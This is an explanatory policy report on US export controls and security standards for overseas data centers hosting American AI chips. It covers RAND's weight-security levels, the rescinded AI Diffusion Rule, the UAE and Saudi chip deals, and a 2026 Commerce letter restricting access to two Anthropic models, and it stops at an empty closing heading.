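# Should overseas data centers hosting US AI chips meet US-set security standards?

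## What the standards would protect, and how US law reaches a foreign data center

The United States controls exports of the most advanced AI chips, the processors companies use to train and run large AI models, but many still go lawfully to data centers in Europe, the Gulf and Southeast Asia. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes and enforces export controls, can attach terms to these sales covering who guards the building, who works in it, who may rent the machines, and what the operator has to report. Since January 2025 the US government has tried this in a worldwide licensing rule (the AI Diffusion Rule, which it never enforced and formally rescinded in November 2026), in chip deals with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, and in the 2026 measures on chip tracking and on renting chips over a network.

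The question arises because American technology is housed on foreign territory. A chip designed by Nvidia in California may sit in a building owned by an Emirati company, staffed by local technicians and guarded by local police. Sometimes the building also stores an American AI model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model. American officials cannot inspect the building at will, but they can decide whether it receives more chips.

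### Theft, diversion and remote access

If an American AI company rents part of a foreign data center to serve customers nearby, the servers there must hold the model's weights to run it. A technician paid by an intelligence service could copy the weights without removing a single chip, and the loss would be permanent. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the research organization RAND (2024) put the cost of running a stolen model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words), against a reported $78 million to train OpenAI's GPT-4. RAND knew of one irreversible leak of a model that was among the most capable of its time, and arguably a second; the models came from Meta and the French company Mistral. These leaks are evidence that weights do get out, but rather weak evidence about theft from foreign data centers, because neither was a break-in at one.

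Diversion is the physical movement of a chip to a buyer or country for which BIS did not license it. For example, a trading company in Southeast Asia might order servers for a data center it is supposedly building, then ship them to Shenzhen. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), BIS's interim rule of November, lists Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil as countries with a higher than normal risk of diversion. In May 2025, BIS gave exporters a list of warning signs, including a data center that cannot show it has the power, cooling and floor space to run what it has ordered.

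A company in Shanghai that is barred from buying the chips can use them without theft or smuggling by renting them from an operator in Malaysia and logging in remotely. For years, US export controls did not cover such rentals. BIS advised in January 2009 that supplying computing capacity over a network falls outside its regulations, and it confirmed that view in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The November 2026 rule narrows this gap but does not quite close it.

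A protection against one of these losses may be useless against another. Guards, badge readers and background checks make it harder to copy weights or carry servers out, but they don't stop the Shanghai tenant, who gets access with a contract and a password. Location verification, meaning any method of confirming that an exported chip is where its license says it should be, would expose the trading company. It would miss the bribed technician and the tenant, because in those cases the chips are where they should be. Screening customers might catch the tenant, if the operator can find out who really owns the company that signed the contract.

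Some measures that protect model weights can make it harder to monitor tenants. Confidential computing hardware keeps data encrypted while a chip works on it. RAND recommends it because it hides the weights from a data center's own staff, but it would also hide a tenant's work from them, making it harder for the operator to tell whether a barred company is training a large model. So a foreign data center can be very secure in RAND's sense while a Chinese laboratory trains its models there.

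### From a US statute to a building abroad

The authority comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. According to GAO, the audit office of Congress, the act lets the Commerce Department keep a list of controlled items, require licenses for them, and investigate and punish violations. The licenses can cover exports from the United States, reexports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. The last two matter for data centers because they mean the controls still apply to a chip after it is delivered. For example, a Malaysian company may need a US license to sell its servers to another company in Malaysia.

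To decide which chips to control, and how many are too many, BIS needs a unit. It uses total processing performance (TPP): operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip of the 2022 generation, performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second:

1,979 × 8 = 15,832, or roughly 15,800 TPP.

At 16 bits the chip is half as fast, about 989 trillion operations per second, and 989 × 16 comes to almost the same number. Multiplying by bit length keeps a chip from looking twice as powerful merely because it does coarser arithmetic. TPP can also be added up across all the chips in a data center. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the threshold in the November 2026 rule is 12,000,000 TPP for companies headquartered in Macau or in countries under a US arms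 embargo, including China. At 15,832 TPP each, that is about 758 H100s.

Nvidia's leading chips are made in Taiwan and can be shipped to Abu Dhabi without passing through the United States, so a law that covered only exports from US territory would miss them. BIS reaches them through the foreign direct product rule, which extends US control to chips made abroad with US technology. The version for AI chips, in BIS's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, has two parts, the first of which concerns the product. The chip must be of a controlled type, and it must either be the direct product of specified technology or software under US control, or come from a plant where some essential piece of equipment is the product of specified US technology. A single such machine satisfies the equipment test, even if it was built outside the United States or is used only for testing.

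The second part concerns the destination. In the November 2024 text, it covered certain groups of countries, plus companies anywhere that were headquartered in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. The scope is now worldwide, and BIS kept it that way in November 2026 when it removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, as Morrison Foerster notes.

The foreign direct product rule makes a chip subject to US regulations, but that alone does not mean anyone needs a license. Whether a license is required depends on the type of chip, the country, the customer and the use. When a sale needs no license, BIS cannot use one to impose security conditions. The AI Diffusion Rule would have required a license almost everywhere. Now that it is gone, an ordinary sale to a data center in Germany generally doesn't need a license unless the seller knows that the chips will serve barred customers on a large scale.

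Where BIS requires a license, it can attach conditions. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved some chip sales to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. According to the law firm Morgan Lewis, in *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026), approval depends partly on the recipient screening its own customers to prevent unauthorized remote access. The foreign company therefore accepts an American rule about its own conduct to get the chips. Conditions on guards, staff or network security would work the same way.

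For many of the controls that depend on how an item is used or who the customer is, a company is liable only if it has "knowledge" of the violation, but the regulations count awareness of a high probability as knowledge. In July 2025 an exporter agreed to a $140 million penalty on that basis, which Morgan Lewis describes as the first of its kind. General Prohibition 10 also forbids anyone to use, store, finance or service an item while knowing that a violation has occurred or is about to occur, so a bank that knowingly lends against smuggled servers can break US export law even if it exports nothing. BIS has warned that violators may face prison, fines or the loss of export privileges.

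For a foreign operator with no American assets, the most effective threat is probably the loss of future chips. If so, it would have the most influence on companies that plan to keep expanding and the least on a buyer who already has all the chips he wants or who plans to dissolve the company once the servers arrive.

### RAND's security levels

Whether US law reaches a foreign data center is a separate question from what a standard should require. Much of the debate about protecting model weights uses terms from RAND's 2024 report, which ranks security levels by the strength of the attacker each should stop.

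| Level | Attacker that the system should usually stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random |
| SL2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate or untargeted effort |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, and insiders such as disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies |
| SL5 | The handful of operations to which the most capable states give top priority |

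To build the scale, the RAND team interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. The team cataloged 38 ways to get at a model's weights, from unpatched software to bribery, armed break-in and military takeover. The experts then scored how feasible each method was for each class of attacker, from 1 to 5. A defense generally belongs to the lowest level whose attackers could plausibly carry out the attack it is meant to stop.

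At SL3, the data center is guarded or locked at all times, and staff sweep it for intruders and unauthorized devices. Employees work with the model weights only through software that makes copying difficult, sensitive steps need approval from more than one person, and the company runs a program to detect insider threats. An attacker would have to get through two independent layers of security to reach the weights at SL3, and eight at SL5. SL5 also requires that the weights, outside production use, stay on a network with no outside connection. Everyone who enters an SL5 data center is supervised, the hardware disables most communication, and protection matches what the US government requires for its most sensitive classified information.

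In 2024 RAND judged SL5 "currently not possible". It described cost mainly in qualitative terms, saying that cost and effort rise significantly from level to level and that SL4 already requires companies to give up more productivity and convenience than the levels below it. RAND thought companies could carry out most of its urgent recommendations within about a year, though the leading AI companies had not yet done so comprehensively. Measures against the most capable states might take about five years to develop and deploy, probably with help from national security agencies.

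Most data centers abroad exist to serve customers over the internet, and RAND held that, at the time of its report, nobody could protect a model that interacts with the internet against the most capable attackers. The report also mostly assumes that the thief is a foreign state working in secret. RAND expects protection to be significantly harder than its analysis implies where the local intelligence service has a record of using state power on its own soil. An American company in a foreign data center has to consider that the host government can send in police with a warrant.

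The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about the upper levels. Some held that SL3 measures would stop anybody, and others that no system would seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND also said that its lists were neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. A regulator who wanted to put "SL4" into a license would first have to turn a list of suggestions into requirements that an inspector could check. Existing government standards do not supply those requirements by themselves. FedRAMP High, the strictest of the US government's baseline sets of security controls for unclassified cloud services, is just one of the dozens of entries RAND lists for SL4.

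The scale also covers only model weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the approach to the techniques and know-how behind the models, listing 44 lines of attack and defining five levels of its own. Some of that knowledge can leak in a short conversation, which no data center rule will prevent. Neither scale can be used to check whether a chip has been smuggled or who is renting it.

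### What a case for US-set standards has to establish

A case for such standards needs four claims that all hold for the same risk. For example, evidence that Chinese companies rent American chips on a large scale does not support requiring stronger physical security.

BIS says it is worried that advanced computing power could support weapons development and cyber-espionage. That worry justifies a standard only if there is evidence that chips or model weights in foreign data centers reach the wrong hands, or probably would, and that the risk is large enough to matter.

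The standards must reduce the risk. RAND's work suggests that SL3 measures would stop criminals and many insiders. It provides much weaker evidence that any standard a commercial operator could meet today would stop a determined major state, let alone the country hosting the data center.

Someone must be able to check compliance. An inspector can see a fence if the host government lets him in, but it is harder to identify a tenant's real owner behind three shell companies. Weak checking reduces the benefit of a standard. If a standard would cut thefts by 60 percent in buildings that follow it, and only half of the approved buildings do, the actual cut is 30 percent.

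Last, the standards must do more good than harm. Operators must pay for guards and audits and accept delays, and some buyers will switch to another supplier. Nvidia would lose revenue, and the United States would lose influence. A data center filled with Chinese chips needs no American license, so BIS can't set conditions there or collect reports. A stricter standard may therefore make each remaining data center safer but reduce the number the United States can influence. How bad that trade is depends on how good the rival chips are and how many of them buyers can get.

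## The January 2025 rule: one security standard for approved data centers

In October 2024, BIS began letting foreign data centers apply for approval in advance. According to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, American exporters could ship chips to an approved operator, called a Data Center Validated End User (VEU), under one general authorization instead of applying for a license each time. Export Compliance Daily (2024) reports that applicants had to list current and potential customers, disclose dealings with companies on US blacklists, and describe who could enter the building or log in to the machines. BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* mattered only in countries where the chips needed a license, which excluded much of the world.

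Three months later, the AI Diffusion Rule removed that limit. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) required a license to export advanced AI chips to any country, but eased the requirement for favored countries and for operators that accepted a common set of security conditions.

### Country groups and quantity limits

BIS set the loosest restrictions for the United States and 18 partners: Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia, New Zealand, Britain, Norway and ten members of the European Union. It chose places whose governments had measures against diversion and where it expected companies to use advanced AI in ways that served shared interests. A company based and operating in one of these places could generally buy chips without a license if it certified, among other things, that it would not rent outsiders enough computing power to train the most advanced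 models. BIS continued to presume that it would deny licenses for Macau and arms-embargoed countries such as China.

All other countries fell into a middle group, which included Mexico, Switzerland, Poland and Israel (Fortune, 2025). Buyers in these countries had three main ways to get the chips.

| Route | Limit in TPP | Rough equivalent in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, no license | 26.9 million per buyer per year | 1,700 |
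| Ordinary license | 790 million per country for 2025–2027 | 50,000 |
| National VEU | 633 million per company per country in early 2025, rising to 5,064 million in 2027 | 40,000, rising to 320,000 |

BIS could double a country's limit if that country's government gave Washington assurances about protecting the chips. BIS set the national VEU limits to stay about 12 months behind the cluster size it expected developers to need to train the most advanced models.

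Companies from the favored countries could instead apply for universal VEU status, a single approval for data centers almost anywhere. BIS set the limits for this status as shares of the company's total computing power. For example, an American cloud company that owns the equivalent of a million H100s would have to keep at least 500,000 in the United States. It could place at most 250,000 outside the favored countries, with no more than 70,000 in any single country outside that group, such as Brazil.

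BIS was in effect offering operators more chips in exchange for better security. Under ordinary licenses, all buyers in Brazil together could install about 50,000 H100s over three years. One approved Brazilian operator could have 320,000 by 2027 if it met the security conditions and its government had reached an arrangement with the United States.

### What an approved operator had to do

BIS set the conditions for both kinds of VEU in the 19 paragraphs of Supplement No. 10 to Part 748 of the export regulations. Paragraph 14 covers the building and its networks. The data center had to meet NIST 800-53, the US government's catalog of security controls, at a level consistent with FedRAMP High, plus nine more controls from the same catalog. A FedRAMP-accredited assessor had to certify this every year. BIS allowed no windows in the server area and required either roving guards around the clock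 or a perimeter alarm with a 15-minute response. Operators also needed ways to detect tampering and procedures to prevent anyone from seizing the chips.

Paragraph 15 deals with attacks specific to AI. Operators had to log how customers used the system and follow the National Security Agency's guidance on deploying AI securely. They had to keep the most advanced models' weights on devices that no other organization used, and limit how fast data could leave through any connection to those devices. If someone could extract the weights through a connection within six months, the operator could offer access only through a narrow, reviewed interface. For weights that take up one terabyte, this restriction would apply to any connection that can send more than about 63 kilobytes per second.

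Under paragraph 18, operators had to vet everyone with unescorted access and run a program to detect insider threats. They had to exclude people who had worked for the government, military or intelligence service of Macau or an arms-embargoed country, and look more closely at anyone who had worked for a company based in one of those places. An engineer who had spent two years at a Chinese cloud company could be hired only after the operator checked for continuing ties.

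Companies had until January 15, 2026, to comply with these three paragraphs, eight months longer than for the rest of the rule. BIS explained the delays only by saying that companies needed time to study the rule and comment on it. It probably allowed the extra eight months because an operator might have to rebuild part of a data center, pass an outside audit and vet its whole staff.

Other conditions dealt with diversion and ownership. An operator had to agree on a shipment security plan with its chip supplier and report any theft within 30 days. It had to have no ties to military customers in the countries of concern and stop depending on advanced chips and networking equipment from Chinese companies. It also had to give BIS a count of the chips at each facility twice a year, including those it had lost, scrapped or resold. BIS could audit an operator's records and buildings, and revoke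 its approval if it refused.

The terms on renting out chips were looser. An approved operator needed permission to train the most advanced models outside the favored countries, or to rent chips for such training to a company based outside them. But BIS expressly allowed operators to rent out chips for inference, which means running a finished model. A commercial company in Shanghai could therefore have rented chips in Malaysia to run its chatbot, unless some other prohibition applied.

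On RAND's scale, the rule's conditions look closest to SL3, the level meant to stop criminal syndicates and disloyal employees. Both include guards, insider-threat programs and narrow interfaces to the weights. Because SL4 requires much more than FedRAMP High, a FedRAMP High certificate alone would be weak evidence that a data center could keep out a leading state-backed hacking group. BIS also did not include SL5's requirement that operators keep stored weights off outside networks.

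The larger omission is probably the threat from the host government. The vetting would exclude a former Chinese intelligence officer, but not necessarily a technician who reports to the host country's intelligence service. The required procedures against seizure would do little to prevent a seizure by the local police.

### The control on model weights

BIS also added the weights of the most advanced models, those trained with at least 10^26 operations, to its control list under a new entry, ECCN 4E091. Running at 40 percent of peak speed, 30,000 H100s would take about 98 days to perform that many operations. The 50,000 H100s that a middle-group country could license by default would take less than two months if they were all in one cluster. A fixed threshold like this covers more developers as chips get cheaper and more plentiful.

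The control applied only to closed weights, meaning those the developer has not published. BIS also exempted any closed model less capable than the best published one, because a thief would have no reason to steal it. BIS used a new foreign direct product rule to extend the control to models trained abroad on chips subject to US regulations.

An exception let companies from the favored countries store controlled weights in any country outside the embargoed group, if the data center met the requirements in paragraphs 14, 15 and 18. An American cloud company could therefore store an American model's weights in Warsaw, while a Polish company there would face a presumption of denial.

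BIS justified the control mainly by arguing that copied weights can be sent anywhere instantly, and that whoever holds them can more easily remove the safeguards that stop a model from helping with, for example, a biological weapon. BIS set the threshold at 10^26 training operations because models trained with less computation were already available around the world.

This has two fairly serious problems. Training computation is only a proxy for what a model can do, and BIS conceded that better measures might appear. The exemption for published weights also meant, oddly, that a developer could need a license to send its weights to a company in Brazil but not to post them online for everyone. BIS replied that it knew of no published model trained above the threshold, and that for the time being the benefits of open models to researchers and small companies outweighed the risks. That judgment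 was about the models of January 2025, and BIS said it would keep watching.

BIS did not restrict access to models over the internet. A customer in Brazil could still send questions to an American model, because the rule restricted only where the model's weights could be located.

### The Fable 5 letter

In June 2026 the Commerce Department also restricted access, through a private letter to Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company that it needed a license before giving any foreign national access to Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones on short notice, so it shut off both models for everyone.

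In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it believed the government had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The company had reviewed a demonstration and found that it exposed only minor software flaws, which other public models could also find. Anthropic supported letting the government block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

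The department withdrew the order on June 30. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the controls.

The legal basis was new. The department had often sent such letters to stop particular chip sales to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Lutnick relied on a power over emerging technologies and a regulation about military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. He applied both to every foreigner and treated remote use of a model as an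 export, though BIS had said for years that it was not. One possible defense is that each answer a model gives might itself count as controlled technology, but an essay in the Harvard Law Review objects that the letter named the models, not their answers.

In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (2026), four members of Congress from both parties asked what criteria the department had used and whether other models had the same abilities. BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, defended the letter at a House hearing in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he said it was based on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model and that such letters did not need the review by other departments that license applications get.

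A letter is faster than a rule. This one took effect the same day, while the Diffusion Rule gave companies four months. But a letter is a poor way to set a standard for data centers, because operators cannot plan for criteria they have never seen. A foreign data center could have met every requirement in Supplement No. 10 and still lost access to the model the same day. Sobhan reports that some European lawmakers called this power to cut off access a "kill switch" and a reason for Europe to build its own AI.

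### Objections to the security conditions

The Diffusion Rule had drawn 67 comments by May 2025, according to BIS's docket. Ken Glueck (2025), in *Export Control Diffusion Confusion*, had attacked a draft ten days before the rule was published. Glueck is an executive vice president at Oracle, which runs cloud data centers around the world. He objected that the US government designed FedRAMP High for its own sensitive data, that thousands of commercial data centers did not meet it and had no reason to, and that requiring it would change the economics of building them.

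The rule's exceptions are BIS's answer to Glueck's point about cost. A French company buying chips for use in France needed no FedRAMP assessment, and neither did a Mexican hospital buying a few hundred. But the exceptions help Oracle very little, because BIS counted the small-order allowance against the ultimate parent company. A global cloud provider would have had about 1,700 H100s a year to share among all its sites. To expand in the middle group, it would in practice have needed VEU status and the audits that came with it. Glueck's point therefore holds for the companies that mattered most, though he didn't estimate the cost.

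His argument about data storage is less convincing. He wrote that FedRAMP High requires operators to store US government data in the United States. But BIS adopted the security requirements for data centers that it knew would be abroad, so it can hardly have meant to include that one.

Glueck also doubted that the danger was real. He argued that American cloud providers watch their chips closely because the chips earn money, and that nobody could secretly gather enough of them to train a leading model. BIS pointed to public reporting that Chinese companies had used foreign subsidiaries to buy controlled chips in countries without license requirements. Both may be right, since Glueck was describing large American operators and BIS was describing other buyers. If so, strict conditions are easier to justify for a little-known company in Southeast Asia than for Oracle.

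### Objections to caps and country groups

Most of the anger was about how many chips companies could export and to which countries. Glueck claimed that the rule would shrink the global market for American chip companies by 80 percent and hand it to China, but he showed no calculation. NVIDIA called the rule misguided and said the government had been wise not to dictate the design, marketing and sale of mainstream computers. Fortune (2025), citing the New York Times, reported that Microsoft had also lobbied against the rule. Critics quoted by Breaking Defense (2025) feared that Chinese companies would dominate the world market, arguably as they had with drones after the United States limited its own drone exports.

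Anthropic, by contrast, urged the government to keep and strengthen the rule in its *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), warning that delay would give China time to smuggle chips through third countries. In response to fears of Chinese competition, it argued that China did not have enough good chips to sell. Huawei's newest chip did half as much computation per watt as Nvidia's, and only about 20 percent of the chips made for an earlier Huawei model were free of defects.

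The low yield is the better evidence because it limits how many chips there are to buy, whereas a buyer with cheap electricity may accept an inefficient chip. But both figures date from early 2025, so they support the caps only while the shortage lasts. The companies' interests also differed. Nvidia earned more from chips sold abroad than at home, according to Fortune, while Anthropic sold access to models, which BIS had left unrestricted.

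Host countries objected to the grouping itself, which split the European Union, with ten members in the favored group and seventeen outside it. A German operator needed a certificate to buy chips in bulk, but a Polish one needed a license or an agreement between Poland and the United States. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the change as a move from controls aimed at China to a system that also decided where chips could go and how their owners had to secure them.

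BIS could have kept the security conditions, such as audits, staff vetting and chip counts, without the country caps, or required them only of large data centers. Glueck accepted controls on the very largest sites, and suggested that the government find out who ran them and who their customers were. In a later post, *America Last* (2025), he wrote that the industry and the China hawks both wanted to beat China. But dropping the caps would have removed BIS's main inducement for operators in the middle group to seek approval, and BIS would have had to require the security conditions in each license.

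### The decision not to enforce

In May 2025, the month companies were due to start complying, the Trump administration's Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the entire rule, which it said "would have stifled American innovation" and burdened companies with new requirements, as Just Security recounts. BIS told its enforcement officials not to apply the rule and promised a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*.

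Supplement No. 10 was still in the regulations in August 2026, according to a copy on CustomsMobile. But enforcement ended eight months before paragraphs 14, 15 and 18 were due to take effect, so the rule never required any data center to meet them. Glueck's warning about their cost and BIS's confidence in the protection they would provide remain untested.

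## The Gulf chip deals: security terms set by negotiation

When the Commerce Department stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025, it promised a replacement. That July, Senators Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, asked for a rule with "strong, robust security requirements on overseas facilities," according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Lawmakers call for robust export controls in AI regulations*. A year later, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security still relied on the Diffusion Rule's worldwide license requirement, which it enforced only for certain groups of countries and for companies based in Macau or an arms-embargoed country.

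The American AI Exports Program, which President Trump ordered in July 2025, promotes packages of American chips, models and software to foreign buyers. Each package must include measures to secure the AI models and systems, but the order sets no security standard for data centers.

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia were in a country group for which BIS still required licenses. Officials could therefore set security terms there one buyer at a time, and had already begun doing so in the UAE.

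### Microsoft's investment in G42

G42 is the UAE's leading AI company, and its chair is also the country's national security adviser. In January 2024 the House China Select Committee found that G42 had extensive ties to Chinese companies involved in state surveillance and military research. Three months later, Microsoft announced that it would invest $1.5 billion in G42. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo helped broker the deal, according to Axios' *U.S., Microsoft elbow China's AI in Gulf* (2024). Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board, and G42 agreed to remove equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei.

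The two companies also signed an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, which is a contract between the companies that both governments advised on. Microsoft says the agreement requires them to meet or exceed US standards in areas including cybersecurity, physical security, export controls and customer checks. It reportedly bars G42 from using Microsoft's services or AI chips for surveillance, and requires G42 to get Microsoft's permission before sharing the technology with other governments or militaries. Microsoft has a conflict of interest in enforcing the contract, since it owns part of G42 and relies on it to build data centers.

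CSIS researchers visited the UAE in late 2024 on a trip that the UAE embassy helped arrange. Their report, *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions*, says G42 claimed to have scrapped Chinese hardware worth $1.7 billion to $2 billion, though much of it had already lost value. Microsoft officials told the researchers that Microsoft staff had seen workers remove and discard Huawei equipment. This is fairly good evidence about those buildings, even though it comes from two companies that wanted chip licenses.

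The evidence that G42 cut its financial ties to China is weaker. It gave up its stakes in Chinese companies such as ByteDance, but Bloomberg reported that the stakes went to Lunate, an Abu Dhabi investment company overseen by the same national security adviser as G42. The state telecom company e&, which in 2021 owned 40 percent of G42's data center builder, also kept working with Huawei.

The CSIS team toured one data center and saw G42's list of controls. G42 had voluntarily adopted more than 100 controls from NIST 800-53, the catalog that the Diffusion Rule's conditions drew on. Its export licenses required inspections, computer security monitoring and reports to BIS of any violation. The team found no reason to doubt that the site matched normal American commercial practice, but it could not tell from a list whether the controls would stop a foreign intelligence service. It also doubted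 that commercial-grade security would be enough in either the UAE or the United States as AI advances.

An executive at G42, which was under negotiated terms, complained that compliance was expensive and was driving customers to competitors with less strict controls. He wanted the United States to standardize the requirements and apply them worldwide.

### The Abu Dhabi campus and the chip licenses

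In May 2025, days after the Commerce Department abandoned the Diffusion Rule, the United States and the UAE agreed to cooperate on AI. The centerpiece is a planned data center campus in Abu Dhabi that would draw five gigawatts of power. It includes Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster that G42 is building and that OpenAI and Oracle are to operate. In October 2026, G42 still expected the first 200 megawatts to start running that year, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services*.

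According to CSIS, a separate 100-megawatt data center planned for Microsoft would hold 50,000 to 60,000 H100s. At that rate, Stargate UAE could hold 500,000 to 600,000 and the full campus up to 3 million. The numbers would be lower for newer chips, which each draw more power.

The chips the United States had licensed by the end of 2025 would fill only a small part of that campus. Microsoft measures its own chips in A100s, an older Nvidia chip with just under a third of the H100's TPP.

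| Approval | Chips | Security terms made public |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, under President Biden | Equivalent of 21,500 A100s | General description |
| Microsoft, September 2025 | Equivalent of 60,400 more A100s | General description |
| G42, November 2025 | Equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s | General description, plus G42's outline of its controls |
| Humain (Saudi Arabia), November 2025 | Equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s | General description |

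Microsoft's two sets of licenses cover the equivalent of about 26,000 H100s, assuming Microsoft used TPP for the conversion. It runs these chips in its own cloud. The November license was a bigger step because it let G42 buy its own chips. A month earlier, after reports that the first approvals had excluded it, G42 had argued that it could safely "house — and own" the most advanced chips, according to Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025).

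The license conditions are secret. The Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* mentioned only "rigorous security and reporting requirements" and added that BIS was "engaging with the companies" about them, which suggests some details were still open when the department announced the approvals. Microsoft described its conditions as "stringent" and has published only a summary of its agreement with G42. Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump's AI Deals in the Gulf* said the government had yet to disclose, or perhaps even decide, crucial terms of the May 2025 deals. This secrecy is normal for export controls, because US law generally keeps license information confidential, but it means outsiders cannot compare the terms with the 19 paragraphs the Diffusion Rule would have imposed.

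G42 has given the fullest public account. It keeps American chips in a "Regulated Technology Environment", which it says was approved under Commerce Department and BIS guidelines. G42 lists access controls, staff screening, continuous monitoring and logging, and the separation of regulated systems from others. It says these align with the "principles" of NIST 800-53. The Diffusion Rule would have been more exact, requiring a named level of protection and a yearly outside assessment.

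G42 also plans a "common operating picture" that would continuously verify where the chips are and who controls them, and would use cryptography to track how customers use them. Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, said this could be "unprecedented," according to Circuit's *G42 unveils monitoring system to safeguard U.S.-made AI chips*. In April 2026 the State Department said that G42's secure environment was already operational but that G42 and its American partners were still exploring the tracking system, according to Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026). Such tracking would help most with diversion and remote access.

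### Humain in Saudi Arabia

Humain, an AI company backed by the Saudi government, received its license on the same day as G42, during Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman's first visit to the United States since 2018. Reuters valued 35,000 chips at about $1 billion.

Humain said its projects would use about 600,000 Nvidia chips, according to Particle.news' *U.S. Clears Nvidia AI Chip Exports to Saudi Humain and UAE’s G42*, so the license covers about 6 percent of them. Humain also announced partnerships with the chip companies AMD and Qualcomm and the network equipment maker Cisco. Elon Musk's AI company xAI agreed to be the first customer of a roughly 500-megawatt data center in Saudi Arabia. If xAI runs its own models there, it will presumably have to store their weights in a Saudi company's building.

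The Commerce Department described the conditions for Humain and G42 in identical words, but little else about Humain's safeguards is public. G42 had spent two years trying to persuade Washington that it was trustworthy, and its contract with Microsoft gave an American company a say in its security. Humain has American suppliers and an American tenant, but neither role makes a company responsible for guarding the building or vetting the staff. Humain's secret conditions may be just as strict as G42's, but the public has less reason to be confident that they are.

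### The Iran war

The United States and Israel began striking Iran in February 2026. Iran hit data centers in the Gulf during the war and threatened Stargate UAE, according to *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2026).

The security standards in the Diffusion Rule were not designed for missile attacks. Guards, alarms and windowless server rooms can keep out a thief but can't stop a missile. Some controls in NIST 800-53 would help after an attack because they cover backup sites and recovery, but they would restore the customers' service, not the chips. Defending the building is a job for the host country's armed forces and its allies, so no license condition on the operator could provide that defense.

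A missile strike destroys chips and interrupts service, but it does not give Iran a copy of the model weights or China a supply of chips, so the strikes are not evidence that standards against theft fail. They do show that a data center can meet a strict security standard and still be a dangerous place to put expensive hardware. Leber and colleagues expect companies to be slow to build in the region while the war continues.

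An attack could make theft easier, though. Guards might flee, and damaged servers might leave for repair or scrap without a proper count. A standard could require operators to plan how they would erase weights and account for every chip in an emergency.

### License-free chips for the UAE

The war also helped the UAE get better terms. In July 2026, BIS issued *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, a rule that cited the country's "key role" in the operation against Iran. It moved the UAE into one of the most favored country groups and let certain buyers there receive advanced AI chips without a license. The buyers are the UAE's government agencies, including its armed forces; G42 and its cloud subsidiary Core42; and eight American companies: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI.

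The rule sets no requirements for guards, audits, staff vetting or the protection of model weights. According to Leber and colleagues, the security conditions the Commerce Department imposed on earlier shipments no longer apply, and neither do the limits on remote access from China. Only a first batch of chips had reached G42 when they wrote in August, so the government gave up most of its license conditions before it could see how they worked at scale.

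Squire Patton Boggs' *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* argues that press reports exaggerated the change, because BIS must still approve recipients by name. Other Emirati companies must get a license or apply to join the list. The Commerce Secretary then has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the national security adviser.

BIS also kept its rules on forbidden users and uses, and in November 2026 it added its remote-access rule to them, as Morrison Foerster explains. G42 would therefore probably need a license again to serve Chinese customers on a large scale. This covers part of the gap that Leber and colleagues identified, but it does not protect model weights from theft.

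Saudi Arabia did not get the same upgrade, so Humain still needs licenses, and BIS can still attach conditions to them. Rather oddly, G42, the company that no longer needs a license, has published the most about its security, while Humain has published little.

Leber and colleagues expect other Gulf states to seek similar treatment. Qatar may have negotiated its own terms. iFynx's *Qatar’s 300,000 AI Chips* (2026) gives Qatar's allowance as 300,000 chips through 2028, two-thirds of them for data centers run by American companies. The source is a software company's blog post, so it is weak evidence.

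### The dispute over the deals

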